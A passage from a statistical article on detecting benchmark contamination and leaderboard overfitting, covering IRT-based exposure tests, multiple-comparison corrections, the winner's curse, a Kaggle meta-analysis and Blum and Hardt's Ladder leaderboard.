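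A new model's p-value can also be computed from its rank, as (k + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of clean differences and k is the number of those at least as large as the new model's. A model whose difference exceeds all 47 clean differences gets a p-value of 1/48, or 0.02. But the thinking levels of one model are not independent, and with one configuration from each of the 22 models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/23, or 0.04. With so few models, the 95th percentile is also uncertain, because it depends on the two or three largest differences.

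With a standard error of about 0.2, the minimum detectable difference is about 0.6 logits. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 logits from running at its high thinking level instead of its low one, so the test would reliably detect exposure only if it raised ability by about two thirds of that amount. A threshold of 0.12 would be more sensitive, but many of the models it flagged would have had no exposure.

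### Items that favour some models

The ability test assumes that one number describes a model on both splits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted IRT models to the responses of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that summarising the responses took three abilities rather than one. If a public split had more over-refusal items and a private split more truthfulness items, a model's ability estimates could differ between the splits without any exposure to the public items.

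An item can also be easier for one family of models than for another of equal ability, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured this on five benchmarks with thousands of public models. They rescored the models on the half of the items with the smallest family effects, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other swapped places, compared with 11% to 25% on random halves.

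In a random split, items that suit particular models are divided by chance, so they mostly add noise. In a non-random split, the public items may suit one developer's models, which would raise the public ability estimates of all that developer's models. Zheng and Yang cite evidence that common methods of fitting IRT can be unreliable when there are few models. With fewer than a few dozen reference models, a difference in differences with closely matched accuracies may be the better choice, because it does not require estimating a discrimination parameter for every item.

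### Item parameters that absorb exposure

The ability test first estimates each item's difficulty from the reference models' answers. If some of those models trained on the public items, the items look easier than they are. A public score inflated by exposure then looks normal for items of that estimated difficulty.

Suppose exposure adds 0.6 logits to a model's public ability, and all the tested models are also the reference models. In a linear model like GIM's, the public items look easier by 0.6 times the share of exposed models:

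| Share of reference models exposed | Difference for an exposed model | Difference for a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (tested model left out) | 0.60 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 50% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 75% | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 0 | none left |

When three quarters of the models are exposed, only the clean ones are near a threshold of 0.45, and they look as if they had seen the private items.

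Exposure can also lower an item's estimated discrimination, because strong models no longer do much better on an item that weak models have memorised. The item then has less weight in the public ability estimate, which hides more of the effect of exposure.

GIM's parameters don't have this problem, because every model used to fit them was clean. To check that no single configuration had much influence, Patel and colleagues refitted the parameters 47 times, leaving out one configuration each time. The omitted configuration's estimated ability never changed by more than 0.063 logits. This check could not detect exposure shared by many models, and when it omitted one configuration, the same model's other thinking levels stayed in the fit. These limitations will matter more in future, because Patel and colleagues plan to retire public problems that models have memorised and then refit the parameters.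 If the refit includes models trained after the public release, the new parameters can absorb those models' exposure to the remaining problems. Refitting only on models that predate the release avoids this.

Exams have a similar safeguard. Examiners link different versions of an exam through shared questions, and a leaked question would distort the link. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* recommends first checking whether candidates' answers to the shared questions agree more than ability can explain. Examiners then leave out of the link any questions that fail this check, unless too few would remain. In that case, they provisionally assume that the versions are equally hard and review that assumption after searching for leaked questions.

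## Testing many models on the same two splits

An analyst who tests the gap for each of dozens of models on a leaderboard at the 5% level can expect false alarms even if no model has had any exposure. With 20 unexposed models and independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The tests are not independent, because one unlucky split shifts most models' gaps in the same direction. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw this in data from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle. They randomly divided the private test items into two equal halves 20 times and compared the scores of the 50 leading entries on each half. In each division, most entries did better on the same half, probably because related classifiers fail on the same items.

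For a random split, the correlation between two models' gaps equals the correlation between their results on individual items. The chance of a false alarm among 20 models at the 5% level depends on this correlation:

| Correlation between models | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 1 | 5% |

Every row averages one false alarm (20 × 5%), so when models are similar, fewer splits give false alarms, but those that do give more of them. At a correlation of 0.5, a split that gives at least one false alarm gives 2.4 on average. Three significant gaps on one leaderboard may therefore all come from the same chance difference between the splits.

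### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Three standard corrections need only the models' p-values. For m models and a 5% level:

- **Bonferroni** calls a gap significant if its p-value is at most 0.05/m.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), the third with 0.05/(m − 2) and so on. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.
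- **Benjamini-Hochberg** also sorts them, but compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m. It finds the largest k that meets its threshold and calls that gap and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Suppose ten models have the following six smallest p-values, and the other four are above 0.1. The third is the p-value from the running example:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
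|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0130 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0400 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, six gaps are significant. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, however the models are related. Holm never finds fewer gaps than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler. Benjamini-Hochberg has a weaker guarantee: on average, at most 5% of the gaps it calls significant are false alarms. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for one-sided tests with positively correlated results, and results are usually positively correlated when models share a split. But the 5% is an average over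 many splits, and in one unlucky split most of the flagged gaps may be false.

The choice of correction matters for the 63 models in the GSM1k study. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/63, or 0.0008, so Xwin-Math-13B's gap, with a p-value of 0.0009, is narrowly not significant. It is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, because at least one other model had a smaller p-value and the threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0016. An analyst who plans to accuse a developer publicly should use Holm's method or the joint test below. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a benchmark owner who only wants a list of models to investigate further.

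### Shuffling the split once for all models

Bonferroni and Holm protect against any kind of dependence, so they are too strict when models are similar. A joint permutation test measures the dependence from the models' own answers:

1. Collect every model's result on every item in both splits.
2. Draw a random set of items the size of the public split and label it public. Use the same labels for every model.
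3. Calculate each model's gap under these labels and record the largest one, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. For each model, count the shuffles in which the recorded gap is at least as large as the model's real gap. Their share is the model's adjusted p-value.

In the earlier example of eight items with 70 possible splits, suppose that three models solve four items each, and that model A solves exactly the public ones. Tested alone, A's 100-point gap has a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. If models B and C solve the same four items as A, all three models have the same gap in every split, so the largest gap reaches 100 points in the same 2 splits and the adjusted p-value is still 0.029. If the models instead solve different sets of items, with A solving 1, 2, 3 and 4, B solving 1, 2, 3 and 5, and C solving 1, 2, 5 and 6, each has a 100-point gap in a different pair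 of splits. The adjusted p-value is then 6/70, or 0.086, the same as Bonferroni gives.

In the running example, the 8-point gap has a p-value of 0.007 by Fisher's test. If it is the largest gap among 20 models with accuracies of about 70% and a correlation of 0.5, the p-value rises to about 0.09 with the joint test and 0.14 with Bonferroni. A gap needs to reach about 8.4 points to be significant with the joint test and 8.8 with Bonferroni, compared with 5.7 for a single model chosen in advance. Bandi and colleagues found gaps of up to 9.6 points on MCP-Atlas, and the largest may or may not be significant after these corrections, depending on that model's accuracy.

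Models with accuracies near 50% have noisier gaps than models near 95%, so they tend to produce the largest gap. If the accuracies differ widely, the analyst should divide each gap by its standard error before step 3. As with a single model, the shuffle must copy the way the owner drew the split, including any clusters. The analyst can also run the test on the residuals from a set of reference models, which removes most of the shift the models share.

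### The model with the best public score

The corrections above assume that the analyst tests every model. Often someone has already picked the one with the best public score, and this choice alone creates a gap.

Suppose a developer builds 100 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and picks the one that scores highest on 500 public items. The standard error of each score is 2.05 points. The largest of 100 independent, normally distributed errors averages 2.5 standard errors, so the chosen version should score about 5.1 points too high, or 75%. The developer didn't use private scores to choose it, so its private score will average 70%, and a gap appears even though no version trained on a public item.

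Statisticians call this selection effect the winner's curse. If the private split also has 500 items, an ordinary two-sided test would find a significant gap for the winner about 40% of the time instead of 5%. An analyst who has all 100 versions' answers can account for the selection in the joint test. In each shuffle, the analyst finds the version with the best score on the relabelled public half and records that version's gap. The winner's gap then has to reach about 9 points to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, compared with about 5 points for a version chosen in advance.

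Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tested. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) cites evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, and then released the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a developer with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger rival by privately testing many variants and submitting only the best, while the rival submits one.

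### Why similar models reduce the winner's advantage

The 5.1 points assume that the 100 versions make independent errors. Real versions tend to solve and miss the same items, and luck that they share cannot help one version beat another. With a correlation of r between the versions, the winner's advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). At 70% accuracy on 500 items it is:

| Versions tried | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
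|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 points | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on the image benchmark ImageNet. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the 5.1 points to 3.3. All 66 models classified 28% of the images correctly and misclassified another 5%, so a third of the images did not affect the accuracy gap between any two models.

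Similarity between models also lets a benchmark accurately measure more of them. By the usual calculation, ImageNet's 50,000 test images can measure about 257,000 models, chosen in advance, with 95% confidence that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Mania and colleagues account for similarity and raise this number about fourfold. They reason that if one model's test score is close to its true accuracy, a similar model's score can't be far off either.

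However, the correction needs the right correlation, which depends on what is resampled. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* measured 0.46 for one family of models when it resampled individual questions and 0.92 when it resampled whole subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For 27 variants on 500 items at 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.46 gives the winner about 3.0 extra points, compared with 4.1 if errors are independent. In practice the correction often changes nothing. Of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models the paper examined on one public leaderboard, only three differed significantly even before correction.

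The same selection bias affects the top of a private leaderboard. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favors lucky results, even if the models are uncontaminated and each has run only once on held-out tasks. It corrects the score at every position on a leaderboard, allowing for the dependence between models.

### What 120 Kaggle competitions showed

Kaggle competitions are the largest natural experiment on these questions. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which items are public. Kaggle scores the public and private parts separately but shows only the public score until the competition ends. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and examined in detail the 34 scored by accuracy.

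They first plotted the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the trend line lay close to the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. Entrants who improved their public scores also improved their private ones. In most competitions, the average gap across all submissions was between −2 and +2 points, with about as many negative gaps as positive ones.

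Next they looked at the top 10% of submissions by public score in the four competitions with the most entries:

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Public and private nearly equal |
| Allstate purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | About 1 point better on public |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | About 1 point better on private |
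| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Public and private nearly equal |

Finally, they calculated a p-value for each submission under the random-split null hypothesis that Fisher's test uses. If nobody had overfitted and every submission had its own random split, 5% of the p-values would be below 0.05, 10% below 0.10 and so on. The voting competition came close to this, as did the first submission from each team in the speech and Cdiscount competitions. Elsewhere there were more small p-values than expected. In all four competitions, the top 10% of submissions had the smallest p-values and the first submissions had the largest, which is the order selection and tuning would produce.

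The excess of small p-values is hard to interpret because thousands of submissions shared one split, and one unlucky split can give a whole group of similar models small p-values. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that this explains the sudden jumps in their plots. They could not run a joint permutation test because Kaggle's data contain only total scores.

Allstate is the most suspicious of the four, because chance can hardly explain a one-point gap on splits that large. Selection can't fully explain it either, because among equally good entries with independent errors, the top 10% would score only about 0.4 points too high on the public items. Some real overfitting is plausible, but the leading entries' accuracy was only about a point lower on the private split.

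Five of the 34 competitions had much larger average gaps:

| Competition | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | 852 | 853 | Split was not random: pieces of the same recordings went to both sides |
| Decoding the human brain | About 4,000 in total | | All data came from seven people, and the owner split them by person |
| Text or non-text images | 90 | 210 | Tiny test set |
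| KaKR machine-learning month | 209 | 209 | Tiny test set |
| Review sentiment | 400 | 100 | Tiny test set |

Clusters matter in the brain competition because its seven people can be divided into groups of three and four in only 35 ways. A test that moves whole people between splits therefore can't give a p-value below 1/35, or about 0.029, however large the gap. A reviewer of *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* still defended splitting by person, arguing that a useful model has to work on people it has never seen.

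Roelofs and colleagues conclude that the competitions show little to no sign of overfitting through repeated use of a test set, and that differences between the splits may be the more pressing problem. They suggest a total of 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. Another reviewer more carefully concluded that the p-values are strong evidence that overfitting exists, and that the plots show it is mild. That reading fits the data better, although the shared split makes the p-values weaker evidence.

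### Later evidence from smaller test sets

The muscle-ultrasound challenge of 2026 had 103 public images and 206 private ones, far below the suggested minimum. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, Soheil Kooklan compares the public and private effects of 65 single changes to an entry that finished 69th of 690 teams. Of the 29 changes with the largest public effects, 23 had an effect in the same direction on the private images. Of the 20 corrections from the final stage, only 9 did, about as many as expected by chance.

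Kooklan estimated that a late correction had to change the public score by 0.011 to 0.017 to be distinguishable from noise, but most final-stage corrections were based on changes of 0.002 to 0.004. The corrections in the main final entry improved its public score by 0.009 but made its private score slightly worse, by 0.0003, so the public gain did not carry over. A cautious alternative, with only one global adjustment each for length and thickness, did worse on the private images, because the same 103 public images had guided that choice too.

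Another Kaggle entrant describes a similar experience in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The entrant's submission with the best private score, 0.860, scored 0.844 on the public split, lower than several others. A model that scored 0.856 on the public split scored 0.832 on the private one. The paper calls this overfitting, but the public split had only a few hundred rows. If the scores are accuracies, the standard error on 300 rows is about 2 points, so a 2.4-point drop could easily be chance.

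*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller test, with 11 public and 11 hidden scenarios for industrial AI agents. The organisers ran each team's best public submission on the hidden scenarios, which involved new types of equipment. In the planning track, the average score fell from 54.0% to 42.7%, little more than one scenario. Harder scenarios could explain the drop, but so could selection, because picking the better of two equally good, independent attempts adds about 8 points on a test this small. In the execution track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of −0.13. With 13 teams, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, which is too wide to show that public scores carry no information.

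*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) found that public and private scores across Kaggle typically differ by 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure doesn't measure overfitting, since it counts differences in both directions and one terrible submission widens the range. The famous reversals the paper describes mostly involve changed conditions. In a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by up to about 1.05 because sales had risen every previous June. The trend broke in June 2016, and some of the top 100 teams fell far down the ranking.

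*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents that do machine-learning research won competition medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the experimenters chose the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. Part of that gain is luck, because choosing the highest test score also favors entries that scored well by chance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), by contrast, notes that the gap between validation and true performance usually stays small in research, although it could in principle be large, and seeks an explanation in how far the research process can be compressed.

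### How repeated submissions leak information

Blum and Hardt show how much an entrant can learn from scores alone, with an attack on a leaderboard whose answers are all yes or no:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each item, submit the majority answer of the lists that remain.

With 4,000 public items, each list that survives step 2 is right on about 50.6% of them, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the majority answers are right on about 61% of the public items, while the best single list scores about 52.6%. On the private items, the majority answers are right 50% of the time, because the scores contained no information about those items.

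This bias grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public items, so quadrupling the submissions doubles it. The bias from picking the best of k fixed models grows only as √(log k / n). Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but such fine rounding does not stop the attack.

Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that gives entrants less feedback. It stores each team's best score so far and shows a new score only if it beats the old one by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant learns only that the submission did not beat it by that margin. Scores can improve by a full margin only a limited number of times, which caps how much the entrant can learn. In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n for k submissions and n test examples, so even a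 huge number of submissions adds little error.

The practical version automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This is a loose test, roughly at the 15% significance level, and Blum and Hardt describe it as a heuristic. Under the attack, the error in its scores stayed close to what chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to the photo-quality contest, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, with a few teams in the top ten changing order. Blum and Hardt then tested the public leader against each of the next nine entries on the private items. After a Bonferroni correction, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader, so the changes in order were within sampling noise.

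The Ladder may also help explain why the Kaggle study found so little overfitting. Blum and Hardt note that an entrant who uses the public score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is already following the Ladder's rule. The Ladder assumes that a team can't collect extra feedback through several accounts, and it works only while the answers stay hidden. If a benchmark publishes its public items with answers, developers can score themselves as often as they like, so the owner can use the Ladder only for scores on the private split.
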